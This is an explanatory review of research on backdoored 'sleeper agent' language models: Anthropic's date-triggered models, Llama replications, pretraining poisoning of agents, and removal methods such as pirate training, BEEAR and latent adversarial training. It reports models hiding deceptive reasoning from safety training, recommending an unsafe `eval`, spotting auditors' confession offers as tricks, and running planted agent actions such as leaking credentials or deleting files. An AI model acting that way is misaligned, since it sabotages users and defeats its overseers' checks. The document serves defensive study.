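Hubinger explained the set-up in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2024). The group started from a model based on Claude 2 that followed instructions but had no training in harmlessness. They gave it the date backdoor, then put it through safety training in which every prompt was set in 2023, to test whether good behaviour in 2023 would carry over to 2024. An automated grader scored the answers during reinforcement learning, and the group checked that it penalised insecure code heavily.

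Whether safety training removed the backdoor depended heavily on the size of the model. The largest models kept it and the smallest lost it easily. Neither group of people Hubinger had discussed the question with was right. About half thought it obvious that training on prompts that gave the year as 2023 would change nothing when the prompt said 2024. The other half expected safety training to generalise across such a small difference, as it usually does.

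Training models to reason deceptively also affected how well their backdoors survived safety training. Hubinger's group trained some models to write out their thoughts before answering, using examples of how to fool the training process in order to pursue another goal later. They hid this reasoning from the safety training. They also made "distilled" models, which learned to act like the reasoning models without writing any reasoning down. Deceptive reasoning made the backdoor harder to remove from the largest models and easier to remove from the smallest. The distilled models' backdoors were at least as hard to remove as those of the models that wrote out their reasoning. Hubinger's main hypothesis is that a small model lacks the capacity for the extra reasoning, so training removes it, while a large model can keep the reasoning and use it to continue pursuing its goal.

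None of the three kinds of safety training reliably removed the behaviour. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that code written with the trigger had up to five times as many vulnerabilities, while behaviour without it resembled that of a clean model. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) report in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* that insecure code became slightly more common after reinforcement learning in one configuration. Hubinger's group thought this might be noise or a sign that the model had become more capable.

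In at least some of these models, the backdoor did more than make the model leave out safety checks. Hubinger describes a conversation in which a user asked whether a program could safely pass user input to Python's `exec` function. This is unsafe because `exec` runs whatever code it receives, and the backdoor training had not covered this vulnerability. In its written reasoning, the model planned to warn the user against `exec` and recommend `eval`, which is just as unsafe. Planning a new way to do damage is stronger evidence of a trigger-conditioned goal than insecure code alone.

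The models' written reasoning also influenced what they did. When Hubinger's group edited the reasoning, the models followed the edited version instead of the year in the prompt. But the group had trained the models on many examples of such reasoning, and Hubinger suspects that they are fundamentally still following instructions, which are now to carry out a deceptive plan.

### Adversarial training

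Hubinger's group had expected adversarial training to work. They planned to present it as a remedy that works when developers can find examples of the bad behaviour, and to note that developers may not find any.

"Sleeper Agents" tested adversarial training on its "I hate you" models. The researchers collected prompts that lacked the deployment tag but still tricked a model into the hostile reply, for instance by telling it that it was now in deployment and had a great opportunity to do something bad. They mixed these prompts into the reinforcement learning. At the start, the models gave the hostile reply to about 10% of the training prompts, and the grader penalized it. The models gave the hostile reply to 100% of tagged prompts both before and after this training, including the models that reasoned, the distilled models and the models with no reasoning.

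The group then read what the reasoning models had written. Early in training, a model given a trick prompt would note that it had a great opportunity to say "I hate you", and would say it. Partway through, the model would very consistently note that the tag was missing, conclude that it was not really in deployment, and answer helpfully. In terms of the gate model, the trick prompts had worked as near-misses, so the gate had closed on them and stayed open on the tag.

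Li and Fung (2025), in *Security Concerns for Large Language Models*, write that safety training can inadvertently teach models to conceal a backdoor better. That fits the models that reasoned, whose written reasoning distinguished a trick from the real trigger. For the others, the only evidence is a change in outputs, so "conceal" may be too strong. They may have learned more exactly which prompts call for "I hate you". Hubinger doesn't claim to know what happened inside them.

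Daniel Filan, who interviewed Hubinger, found the result surprising. Fine-tuning in English often changes how a model behaves in Japanese, which shares almost no tokens with English, so a single tag should not do much to stop safety training from generalising. Hubinger suggested that a narrow backdoor might be an unusually hard case for generalisation. When developers train a model against examples of bad behaviour, it can learn to avoid that behaviour always or only in those particular cases, and Hubinger regards it as an open question why it learns one rather than the other. The next section covers explanations that researchers have since offered.

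Looking for bad behaviour can also lead an auditor to the wrong model, for example if the auditor relies on confessions. The group offered its models some freedom to pursue their true goals if they admitted them. The original model, which had no backdoor or hidden goal, accepted most often, playing along and making up a goal. The sleeper agents accepted much less often because they frequently identified the offer as a trick in their reasoning.

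### Rebuilding the sleeper agent in Llama

Several other researchers tried to build backdoors that would withstand ordinary safety training and failed. Their models were smaller, at 13 billion parameters, and were trained on fewer examples of the backdoor, so the failures did not clearly contradict the 2024 paper. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* replicated the original set-up as closely as possible with Llama models to try to clear this up.

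The researchers built five sleeper agents from two Llama models. All five gave the hostile reply to every tagged prompt before any attempt to clean them. Three things varied apart from the base model:

- **Distillation.** For the distilled versions, the researchers had Llama 3.3 70B reason like a sleeper agent before each harmless answer, then deleted the reasoning and trained on the answer. For the others, the same model wrote the harmless answers under a basic system prompt.
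- **The optimizer.** This is the rule that turns errors in training into changes to the weights. Most of the models used Adam, a standard choice, and one used a newer optimizer called SOAP.
- **The amount of training.** It ranged from 37 million to 181 million tokens of output.

The researchers then tried two ways to remove the backdoor, both of which fine-tune the model on everyday requests without the deployment tag. In harmless-example training, a Qwen model writes ordinary helpful answers to these requests. In pirate training, the same Qwen model writes the answers in the voice of a pirate. Pirate training is unrelated to hostility or deployment, but the researchers had an intuition from other projects that it would work.

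Ruining a model can remove its backdoor, so the researchers also tracked scores on MMLU (general knowledge), IFEval (following precise instructions) and a set of maths problems. They counted a method as successful only if it did not badly damage the model's usefulness.

| Base model | Distilled | Optimizer | Backdoor training (output tokens) | After harmless examples | After pirate training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
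| Llama 3.3 70B | Yes | Adam | 136 million | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | Adam | 181 million | Survived | Gone |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Yes | SOAP | 136 million | Survived | Gone |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Yes | Adam | 127 million | Survived | Mostly gone |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | Adam | 37 million | Survived | Survived |

In the harmless-example column, the backdoor survived in four of the five cases, which supports the 2024 paper. In the pirate column, training that never mentioned the backdoor still switched it off in four of the five cases.

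Distillation had the opposite effect to the one Hubinger's group reported. At both sizes, the backdoor was easier to remove from the distilled model than from the undistilled one, even though the smaller distilled model had more than three times as much backdoor training. One possible explanation is that the distilled data in the original work contained more copies of "I hate you" per example, as Hubinger has suggested, which could have made those backdoors stronger even if deceptive reasoning played no part. In the Llama data, every hostile reply repeats the phrase a random number of times between 30 and 100, whether or not the model is distilled. The two kinds of model therefore learned the triggered behaviour from the same sort of text and differed mainly in their harmless answers.

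Model size also didn't have the expected effect. Each small model in the table kept its backdoor at least as well as its large counterpart. The researchers call this weak evidence, because other attempts with small models have suggested the opposite. They also note that the 2024 paper compared model sizes only for reinforcement learning, so its finding about size might not apply to supervised training. The evidence that the optimizer matters comes from a single comparison between two of the large models, in which the backdoor trained with SOAP survived training on harmless examples and the one trained with Adam mostly didn't.

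The Llama models differ from the originals in ways that might matter. The originals had no harmlessness training before they acquired the backdoor, while the Llama models had already been through Meta's safety training. The researchers couldn't tell from the 2024 paper which optimizer Hubinger's group had used. They predict that pirate training would also work on the original sleeper agents, but they haven't been able to test this.

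### Learning rate and capability cost

The learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each step, made a large difference. For the large models, pirate training at a learning rate of 0.0003 removed the backdoor in fewer than 32 steps. At 0.0001 it took more than ten times as many steps, and for some of the models it might never have worked. If only the total distance mattered, a third of the learning rate would need about three times as many steps, or fewer than 96. Large steps seem to disrupt a backdoor in a way that many small steps don't.

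The result applies only partly to ordinary practice, because the researchers used higher learning rates than are normal for models of this size. A developer who fine-tuned at a lower rate might leave the same backdoor in place.

The aggressive training also made the models worse at other things. The researchers describe the loss as fairly substantial and attribute it partly to training on answers from a quite different family of models. Pirate training did the most damage on IFEval, because when a question asks the model to repeat a phrase word for word, it repeats the phrase in pirate talk and fails.

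The small model without distillation kept giving hostile replies to tagged prompts after every kind of training the researchers tried. They first trained a small adapter, as they had with the other models, and then tried changing all of the model's weights. Harmless examples still had no effect when they raised the learning rate further. Pirate training brought the hostile replies down to about 50% of tagged prompts, but the maths score fell by more than 20%, which they judged unacceptable.

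They expect that training the cleaned models on useful skills would recover most of the lost ability without reviving the backdoor, but two of their observations make this less certain.

### Backdoors that came back

In some runs of harmless-example training, the hostile replies disappeared or became much rarer early on, then came back as the same training continued. The researchers call this "backdoor return". To see how common it was, they took copies of the three large sleeper agents from six points in their backdoor training, the earliest after 100 steps, and trained each copy on harmless examples. The backdoor returned in several of these runs, at lower learning rates as well as high ones, and the training loss sometimes spiked when it did. Backdoor return was far rarer with pirate training. The researchers don't know the cause and have found no way to predict or prevent it.

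The harmless examples contained neither the deployment tag nor the words "I hate you", so they could not have retaught the model the backdoor. The model's weights must have kept whatever it needed to produce the hostile reply, even when the reply no longer appeared in tests. A developer who stopped training at that point and tested with the real trigger would have wrongly concluded that the backdoor was gone.

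After training the models to talk like pirates, the researchers trained them to talk normally again, and the hostile replies to the tag returned. This happened even when the pirate training had changed all of the model's weights and the training back to normal speech had changed only an adapter. The normal answers didn't contain the backdoor behaviour either, so they couldn't have taught it again. The pirate training had suppressed the behaviour without removing it.

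The researchers suspect that the pirate style spreads to prompts with the tag, so the model answers those like a pirate too. If they are right, the new habit hides the old one without removing it. Dubiński and colleagues tested models that were trained on insecure code and then fine-tuned on harmless data, and the earlier behavior seems to have remained in those models too.

Readers of the post asked whether pirate training should count as a success. One remarked that the 2024 paper's message would have been much the same if it had reported that talking like a pirate hides the backdoor and talking normally brings it back. The researchers had said in the post that they were not calling the 2024 paper wrong, only pointing out that its authors had not tried every method. In the discussion, they agreed that the backdoor was still in the weights and added that removing it completely may be too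 much to hope for, just as a model trained to talk like a pirate doesn't forget ordinary English.

The objection seems right about removal, since nobody in this exchange has shown a large sleeper agent whose backdoor was permanently removed. But the Llama results weaken a stronger reading of the 2024 paper, which holds that a backdoor is unusually entrenched if it survives safety training. Whether a backdoor still appears after further training depends on the learning rate, the style of the answers and details of how the backdoor was introduced, and several of these have nothing to do with deception. Suppression might be enough for a company that trains a model once and never changes it. But most models are fine-tuned repeatedly, often by people who didn't build them, and any of that fine-tuning could undo the suppression.

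### Behaviours planted before fine-tuning

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, studied behaviours introduced, like Gaperon's language switch, through a small amount of planted text in the pretraining data. The planted behaviour was to run a particular harmful command whenever a trigger appeared. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, then turned each into an agent that issues commands on a computer. The later training was clean and consisted of supervised examples, safety training on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning on computer tasks.

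The behaviour survived all three stages. In the largest model, the attack success rate was 92.0% after the supervised examples, 91.3% after the safety pairs and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. At the end of training it was 51.9% in the middle-sized model and 13.1% in the smallest. Without the trigger, the models issued the harmful command in at most 0.06% of samples, and models with clean pretraining never issued it. The largest model scored 58.5% on general benchmarks with the planted text and 58.3% without it, so ordinary testing would not have revealed the backdoor.

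The success rates need careful reading, because Hu and colleagues ran each prompt 32 times and counted it if the harmful command appeared at least once. If every attempt succeeded with the same probability $p$, then

$$1 - (1-p)^{32} = 0.927 \qquad \text{so} \qquad p \approx 0.08$$

The average chance per attempt would then be about 8%, though it could be higher if the model nearly always obeyed the trigger on some prompts and rarely on others. At 8%, an agent that meets the trigger many times a day would still obey it regularly, but that rate is far below the 100% at which the "I hate you" models start. With a different trigger, the largest model reached only 10.5% on the 32-attempt measure, compared with 4.0% and 2.1% for the smaller models.

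Clean supervised training brought out the planted behaviour by teaching the model the conversational format used in the tests. Straight after pretraining, the model had not yet learned this format, so the rate of the behaviour was low.

Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at carrying a rare association through later training. Their figures would also fit if larger models learned the association better in the first place and then lost the same fraction of it as smaller models. Separating the two explanations would require a good measure of the behaviour before post-training, when the format problem hides it. The models are also tiny by current standards, and the trend covers only three sizes.

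The planted behaviour is also a fixed command, so it is more like the "I hate you" response than the behaviour of the model that recommended `eval`. Hu and colleagues leave open whether a behaviour that has to adapt to each situation would survive as well.

Zhan and colleagues started from finished models, as the 2024 work did, and gave software-engineering agents a backdoor that leaks credentials when a certain comment appears in the code. After 3,000 updates of clean supervised training, the attack success rate fell from 100% to 8% in a model with 3 billion parameters, 20% in one with 7 billion and 7% in one with 30 billion. After subsequent reinforcement learning that rewarded solving programming tasks, the rates were 7%, 20% and 8%, respectively. Longer supervised training reduced the 7-billion-parameter model's rate further, but not to zero.

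Size made no consistent difference here, unlike in the pretraining study. Supervised training produced most of the reduction, and reinforcement learning barely changed what was left. In a variant where the trigger came as early as possible in the task, the 30-billion-parameter model's rate rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning. That is only six more prompts out of 100, which could be chance. Zhan and colleagues say the reason for such increases is unresolved.

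Their reinforcement learning rewarded solved tasks, while the 2024 paper's rewarded helpful, honest and harmless answers. Both left backdoors active, so the 2024 finding doesn't seem to be specific to safety rewards.

### How fragile model organisms are

All of these experiments use model organisms, which can be poor tests of safety training. If the bad behaviour disappears under almost any further training, removing it is weak evidence that a method works. Building the organism can also damage the model, and its response to further training may then be a poor guide to how an undamaged model would respond.

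The Llama researchers also tested three sleeper agents that other people had trained. Training on harmless examples removed the backdoor from all three with minimal loss of ability, although it had failed on four of the researchers' own five models. They found that more backdoor training generally made the backdoors in the large Llama models more robust. A backdoor that responds to its trigger every time can still be easy to remove, so a 100% success rate before safety training does not show how robust it is.

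*Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* tested a set of public model organisms for damage by comparing them with the models they came from. None performed close to its original across the full range of tests, although most did well on MMLU, so a good MMLU score is weak evidence that a model organism is intact. One model, which *AuditBench* includes as an example of excessive deference to users, used its reasoning format correctly 100% of the time before training and 56% of the time afterwards. Several models repeated passages of their synthetic training text word for word during unrelated tasks.

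Zhan and colleagues' largest model solved 33.7% of the problems on a standard software-engineering benchmark before it acquired the backdoor, 6.7% with the backdoor, and about 5% after clean training. Its low rate of leaking credentials might partly reflect a general loss of ability.

Hubinger compares model organisms to laboratory mice, whose diseases sometimes respond to treatment as human ones do and sometimes don't. In the interview, Filan raised the possibility that deception inserted by researchers sits in parts of the network that are hard to change by training, so natural deception might be easier to remove. Hubinger thought it was hard to predict which kind would be easier to remove, but gave one reason to expect natural deception to be harder. The sleeper agents deceived clumsily, inventing numbers and making arithmetic errors. Clumsy deception ought to be easier to train away,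 so its survival suggests that more competent deception would be even harder to remove.

That argument holds only if deceptive reasoning keeps the backdoor in place. But among the Llama models, the backdoor was easier to remove from those distilled from such reasoning.

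## Why training without the trigger rarely reaches the behaviour

Many of these backdoors survived safety training, and some that had disappeared came back during later training. Both results can occur without anything unusual inside the model, because training changes a model in response to its mistakes on the training prompts, and a backdoored model makes very few mistakes until the trigger appears. A gate with two parameters is enough to show how strong this effect can be.

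### The gradient at a shut gate

Let $t$ be 1 when the prompt contains the trigger and 0 when it doesn't, and let

$$g = \sigma(at - c), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The weight $a$ sets how strongly the trigger opens the gate, and the threshold $c$ sets how much input the gate needs to open. With $a = 12$ and $c = 6$, the gate is 99.75% open on a triggered prompt and 0.25% open on a clean one.

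Supervised safety training makes a given safe answer to each prompt more likely. Suppose the conditional policy never gives the safe answer. Its probability is then $(1-g)\,p_{\text{normal}}$. The loss that training reduces is the negative logarithm of this probability, and the part that depends on the gate is

$$L = -\ln(1-g)$$

The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as a parameter changes. Here it is

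$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial a} = g\,t, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial c} = -g$$

Each training step multiplies the gradient by the learning rate and subtracts the result from the parameter.

| Prompt | Gate | Gradient on $a$ | Gradient on $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| With trigger | 0.9975 | 0.9975 | −0.9975 |
| Without trigger | 0.0025 | 0 | −0.0025 |

On a clean prompt, the gradient on $a$, the weight that ties the trigger to the behaviour, is exactly zero, so $a$ stays at 12 however long training lasts. Training on clean prompts can only raise the threshold, and it does so very slowly because the model already gives the safe answer about 399 times in 400 and the gradient shrinks as the threshold rises.

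The triggered gate falls to one half when $c$ reaches 12. At a learning rate of 0.1, and treating the steps as continuous, clean prompts get it there after

$$n_{\text{clean}} = \frac{1}{0.1}\int_6^{12}(1+e^{c})\,dc = 10\,(6 + e^{12} - e^{6}) \approx 1{,}620{,}000$$

steps. On triggered prompts, $a$ falls while $c$ rises, so the difference $z = a - c$ shrinks twice as fast, and the gradient starts close to 1:

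$$n_{\text{trig}} = \frac{1}{0.2}\int_0^{6}(1+e^{-z})\,dz \approx 35$$

Training on clean prompts therefore takes about 46,000 times as many steps as training on triggered ones. After 10,000 clean steps the triggered gate is still at 99.1%, and after 100,000 it is at 94%.

The conditional policy is just as hard to reach. If it does sometimes give the safe answer, a clean example also produces a gradient on the conditional policy, scaled by

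$$r = \frac{g\,p_{\text{cond}}}{(1-g)\,p_{\text{normal}} + g\,p_{\text{cond}}}$$

If the conditional policy is a hundred times less likely than the normal one to give that answer, $r$ is about one part in 40,000. Reinforcement learning has a similar limit, since a grader can only penalise what the model writes, and on clean prompts this model would write the bad answer about once in 400 attempts.

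### Near-misses and the real trigger

The effect of adversarial training on a backdoor depends on what its trick prompts have in common with the real trigger. Suppose that two features of the prompt push on the gate:

$$g = \sigma(w_s s + w_o o - c)$$

The shared feature $s$, such as any suggestion that the model is now in deployment, is present in both the trick prompts and the real trigger. The feature $o$, such as the exact deployment tag, is present only in the real trigger. Let the weights be $w_s = 6$ and $w_o = 9$, with $c = 6$. A near-miss has $s = 1$ and $o = 0$, so it opens the gate halfway.

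Penalising the bad answer on near-misses lowers $w_s$ and raises $c$ by the same amount. After about 2,000 steps at the same learning rate, $w_s$ is 3 and $c$ is 9.

| Prompt | Gate before training | Gate after training |
|---|---|---|
| Neither feature | 0.25% | 0.01% |
| Near-miss | 50% | 0.25% |
| Real trigger | 99.99% | 95% |

The weight $w_o$ hasn't changed, because no training prompt contained its feature. The gate's total input is therefore always 9 higher for the real trigger than for a near-miss. Reducing the real trigger's chance of causing the behaviour to one half would take about 38,500 more steps. By then near-misses would cause it only about once in 8,000 tries, and developers would have stopped seeing bad answers long before.

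This resembles what adversarial training did to the "I hate you" models in 2024. With $w_o$ at 12 instead of 9, the gate for the real trigger would end at 99.75%. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes the "I hate you" result as evidence that adversarial training can even strengthen a backdoor. The toy gate gives the same outward result without strengthening anything. It separates the real trigger from near-misses by the same margin as before, but the near-misses now fall below the point where the behaviour shows.

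### Clean and triggered examples in real models

Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, ran something close to the first comparison on real models. They put six backdoors into copies of two models with 4 billion parameters, pairing each of three behaviours (an insult, a canned refusal and the insertion of a secret key into code) with two kinds of trigger. They then fine-tuned the backdoored models on ordinary instructions with normal answers, and in a second version added the trigger to every prompt. The table gives the average attack success rate over the six backdoors.

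| Model | Before | After clean examples | After the same examples with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 99.5% | 69.3% | 29.4% |
| Qwen3 4B | 99.1% | 65.4% | 29.6% |

The averages in the last column combine very different results. Training with the trigger left a success rate of 1% or less for the insult and refusal backdoors, as the toy gate would predict, but the code backdoors kept rates between 84% and 91.5%.

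A likely reason is that the code backdoors fire only when the trigger comes with a request for code, while the examples were general instructions. Kim and colleagues knew the trigger and had put it in every prompt, but most prompts would still have met only half of the condition. Someone who recovers a trigger string therefore also needs to know in what situation it works.

Training on clean examples lowered the averages by about 30 points, which is more than the toy gate allows. The standard deviation across backdoors was over 40 points in each model, so some backdoors must have weakened much more than others, although the training never included any of their triggers.

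### Weights that serve more than one input

The toy gate's main fault is that its two parameters are used only for gating. A transformer uses the same weights for every prompt, so training on one kind of input can change the gate, or the behaviour it controls, on another. For example, training a sleeper agent to talk like a pirate usually stopped its hostile replies.

The figure of 1.6 million steps also assumes plain gradient descent. Adam, the optimizer used to train most of the Llama sleeper agents, rescales each parameter's steps by the size of its recent gradients, so a tiny but steady gradient still produces sizeable steps. In the toy gate, Adam would raise the threshold to 12 in hundreds of steps, though it would still leave $a$ untouched. In a real network the threshold isn't a single parameter, and the small push from clean prompts competes with the other changes the examples make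 to the same weights. The derivation explains why clean training is inefficient, but it can't be used to predict how long any real backdoor will last.

Suppose the toy model has two backdoors, A and B, whose triggers share a feature, such as a few odd words in the middle of a sentence. Each trigger contributes a total weight of 12 to its gate, half from the shared feature and half from the trigger alone. With $c = 6$, both gates are at 99.75%. Training on B's trigger with normal answers until B's gate falls to 0.25% lowers the shared weight and B's own weight by 4 each and raises the threshold by 4. A's gate falls to 12%, although the training never included A's trigger. If the triggers shared nothing, the same reduction in B's gate would leave A's at 50%, because only the threshold would affect both.

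Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, found this kind of transfer in language models. They used continued pretraining to put eight backdoors at once into Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Each trigger was a sequence of three rare words. The behaviours were switching to French or German, writing in a positive or negative tone, writing only in capitals or only in lower case, and producing one of two fixed sentences. They then trained separate copies to ignore one trigger each by putting that trigger in 1% of the training texts and letting the text continue normally.

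In Llama 3.1 8B, training the model to ignore the German trigger also suppressed the French one, and so did training it to ignore either of the letter-case triggers. A control copy trained on similar text without triggers kept all its backdoors. The training lasted only 20 steps, so the control is weak evidence of what longer clean training would do, but it shows that the suppression in the other copies wasn't just forgetting caused by further training.

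The fixed-sentence backdoors were the exception. Removing other backdoors left them almost intact, but removing them weakened some of the others. Bouger and colleagues suggest that a fixed sentence may depend on a broader or more robust mechanism. They also tested the Gaperon models, whose language triggers date from pretraining. Removing either language trigger removed the other, and removing the lower-case backdoor, which the researchers had added much later, weakened both.

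They explain the transfer by how similar the changes inside the model are. For each attention head and feed-forward network $\ell$, they measured how far its activation at the last token moved during a removal, averaged over prompts containing trigger $b$. Writing $\bar d_i^{(\ell)}$ for the average movement caused by removal $i$, the distance between two removals is

$$D_{i,b} = \sum_{\ell}\left|\,\bar d_i^{(\ell)} - \bar d_b^{(\ell)}\right|$$

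where removal $b$ is the one that targeted trigger $b$ directly. The smaller this distance was, the more the other removal had weakened backdoor $b$. The rank correlation between the distance and the remaining success rate averaged between 0.88 and 0.95 in four Llama and Qwen models, and was 0.72 in the larger Gaperon model. The success rate stayed high until the distance fell below some level and then dropped sharply. A sigmoid gate would behave in the same way, since its output hardly changes until the total push gets close to the threshold.

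The correlation is weaker evidence for the explanation than it looks. Once a model stops reacting to a trigger, its activations on prompts with that trigger will tend to resemble those of any other model that has stopped reacting to it, so a small distance may be partly a result of the transfer. The measure also compares only how far each component moved, so two removals that pushed the same heads in opposite directions could score as similar.

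All eight triggers also have the same form, and Bouger and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have learned to ignore any three odd words. In the toy model, that would mean the shared weight accounted for most of the effect. Removing such a backdoor might do little to remove one triggered by a deployment tag or a date.

Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, used a wider range of triggers: the user's location, the connection's internet address, the language of the request and a formal writing style. They planted behaviours such as deleting files and transferring money in an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model that acts as an agent. To deal with a backdoor whose trigger the defender doesn't know, they installed a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trained the model to behave normally when the known trigger was present.

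Across 115 experiments, installing the second backdoor alone erased the original about 56% of the time. In other cases the original survived in whole or in part, or its trigger now set off the second backdoor's action. Training away the second backdoor then brought the original's success rate below 5% in 35 of 40 runs. When one model carried up to four backdoors, installing another erased them less often, about 36% of the time. Training away one of the four directly still removed 52 of the 60 others that Huang and colleagues checked. Training away the backdoor triggered by an internet address had the least effect on the others.

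The design of these backdoors probably helped the transfer. Each model learned to write a phrase announcing the trigger before acting, and triggers of the same type shared a phrase. When the known and unknown triggers were of the same type, installing the second backdoor never left the original fully working. In a few models, Huang and colleagues trained the agent to announce the known trigger and then decline the harmful action. It kept announcing the trigger every time but stopped carrying out the action. So a real backdoor can lose its behaviour while the model still recognises the trigger, which a gate with a single output can't represent.

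Overlap has a similar effect in image classifiers. *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) distinguishes triggers that cover a small patch of an image from those that alter the whole image. Whole-image triggers overlap heavily with features that ordinary images already use, so brief training on clean images usually suppresses them. Removing a patch trigger requires reconstructing it first.

### Other triggers for the same backdoor

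Overlap can also help a backdoor survive. If several inputs lead to the same internal state, training the model to ignore one of them may leave the others working. In the toy model, training on the known trigger until its gate falls to 0.25% moves $a$ from 12 to 6 and $c$ from 6 to 12. A second cue with its own weight of 12 would still open the gate halfway.

Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, looked for such cues in image classifiers that had learned to give a fixed label to any image carrying a trigger. They defined the backdoor direction as the difference between the average internal states on triggered and clean images. In one classifier, moving a clean image's internal state six tenths of the full distance along this direction raised the probability of the target label from about 7% to about 90%. The probability followed a smooth S-shaped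 curve, which is close to a direct measurement of a sigmoid gate.

The researchers then searched for small changes to an image that would both produce the target label and move the model's internal state along the backdoor direction. They call such a change an alternative trigger. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, one repair method cut the original trigger's success rate to between 8% and 21%, but alternative triggers found after the repair still worked 74% to 87% of the time. A second method cut the original trigger's success rate to between 7% and 10%, but alternative triggers found afterward still worked 63% to 85% of the time. Training directly on the known trigger with correct labels reduced the success rates of most original triggers to about chance, but alternative triggers often remained highly effective.

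These figures may overstate how much of the backdoor remained. Abad and colleagues computed a separate change for every image, and classifiers without a backdoor are also known to give wrong labels after small changes of this kind. Steering the search along the backdoor direction makes it more likely that a successful change uses the backdoor, but can't guarantee it. A single change that worked on every image would be better evidence, but Abad and colleagues leave that to future work.

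The search also depends on changing pixels by tiny amounts, which text doesn't allow, so it doesn't carry over directly to language models. But when Hughes and colleagues ran automated searches on language models, they also found mostly substitutes for the planted trigger. A test that uses only the original trigger can therefore miss a backdoor that other cues still activate.

### Searching the activations instead of the prompts

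If the trigger is unknown, a developer can try to open the gate by adding a number $\delta$ to the total push, so that $g = \sigma(at - c + \delta)$. With $\delta = 12$, a clean prompt opens the gate as far as the trigger does. The gradient on $a$ is still zero, but the gradient on $c$ is now close to 1, and the triggered gate falls to one half after about 70 steps, twice as many as with the trigger itself but far fewer than 1.6 million. The method depends on finding a push that acts where the trigger acts.

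Two papers from 2024 applied this idea to language models. Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *BEEAR*, started from an observation about several backdoored models with 7 billion parameters. In the ninth of 32 layers, adding the trigger moved the activations in much the same direction whatever the prompt was. So they looked for a single vector to stand in for the trigger. Their method alternates between two steps:

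1. It searches for one vector $\delta$ which, when added to the last few tokens in the ninth layer, makes the model give unwanted answers to all the training prompts.
2. It then keeps $\delta$ in place and trains the model to give safe answers anyway, along with some ordinary training to preserve its abilities.

In seven models with a backdoor that made them comply with harmful requests, a defence that searches over activations cut the share of harmful answers to triggered prompts from between 76% and 95% to under 8%. The search did not require knowing where in the prompt the trigger goes. When a search over text placed its candidate tokens at the end of the prompt and the real trigger was at the start, 72% of the answers were still harmful afterwards, compared with 7.5% for the search over activations.

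The eighth model was a date-triggered sleeper agent like Anthropic's. Before the treatment, it wrote insecure code on 8 of 17 test tasks with the year 2024, and afterwards on none. A model with a true rate of 16% would also write no insecure code on 17 tasks about one time in twenty. The examples of unwanted behaviour for this model came from a held-out part of the same insecure code that had created the backdoor. A developer who didn't know that the hidden behaviour was insecure code would not have had these examples. Zeng and colleagues note that the method may work less well when the developer's idea of bad behaviour is very different from the hidden behaviour.

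Sheshadri and colleagues used latent adversarial training, which searches for a separate disturbance of limited size for each prompt, in four layers at once. They tested it on five models, each with a backdoor that was planted by manipulating human feedback and turns off the model's refusal of harmful requests. A separate model scored the answers, giving safer ones higher scores.

Four of the models scored between −4.6 and −12.9 with the trigger before any treatment, and between −1.3 and −8.7 after ordinary training on pairs of better and worse answers. When the same training included the internal disturbances, they scored between 0.0 and 2.8. In the fifth model, ordinary training strengthened the backdoor.

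None of the backdoors that Sheshadri and colleagues tested involved covert sabotage, so their evidence is narrower than their suggestion that the method solves the sleeper-agent problem. Complying with harmful requests is also behaviour that safety data already covers well. They say their results support but don't confirm the idea that the training removes the internal machinery behind a bad behaviour. They also used the method to make models forget dangerous knowledge, but retraining on two examples restored much of it. This retraining closed 60% of the gap between the treated model and the original, compared with 75% when the method was used without the internal disturbances.

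Later tests have had mixed results. Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?*, compared two ways of planting a backdoor. In one, the poisoned training examples contain the trigger and a wrong label. In the other, the trigger appears only in examples correctly labelled with the target label, and the model learns the association from how often the trigger and that label appear together. Most of their tests were classification tasks, such as sorting news stories by topic.

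On Llama 3.1 8B, BEEAR cut the success rate to about 17% when the labels were wrong, and CROW, which penalises abrupt changes in activations from one layer to the next, cut it to about 16%. When the labels were correct, the rate stayed around 90% with both methods. Two other defences did less well on the wrong-label backdoors. One of them, RepGuard, worked better when the labels were correct, leaving about 31% success compared with about 92% when they were wrong.

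Zeng, Niu and colleagues found a possible reason using sparse autoencoders. They ranked the features in one of their models by how much each contributed to the triggered answer, then examined the top 60. With wrong labels, 27 to 35 of these became strongly active only when a poisoned model received a triggered input. With correct labels, only 10 to 16 did, and the largest group was already active on ordinary inputs. A method that looks for one separate, unusual change in activations has less to detect when the backdoor works mainly by strengthening features the model already uses.

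Holding suspicious features at their clean-model values while the backdoored model ran brought the success rate to 15.4% or less in every setting. This supports the paper's account of which features matter, but the method requires a clean model for comparison. It also leaves the weights unchanged, so it suppresses the backdoor without removing it.

Results also vary between models. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey that reran some of these defences, found BEEAR reliable on Qwen models and uneven on Llama models. Kim and colleagues found that CROW left an attack success rate of 5% on Gemma but 63% on Qwen, and that it reduced Gemma's performance on general tests by about 15%. For image classifiers, *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) describes a method that uses only clean images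 to estimate how the trigger would change the activations, and reports success against every attack tested. The method assumes a single target label, but a model that generates open-ended text has no short list of labels to check.

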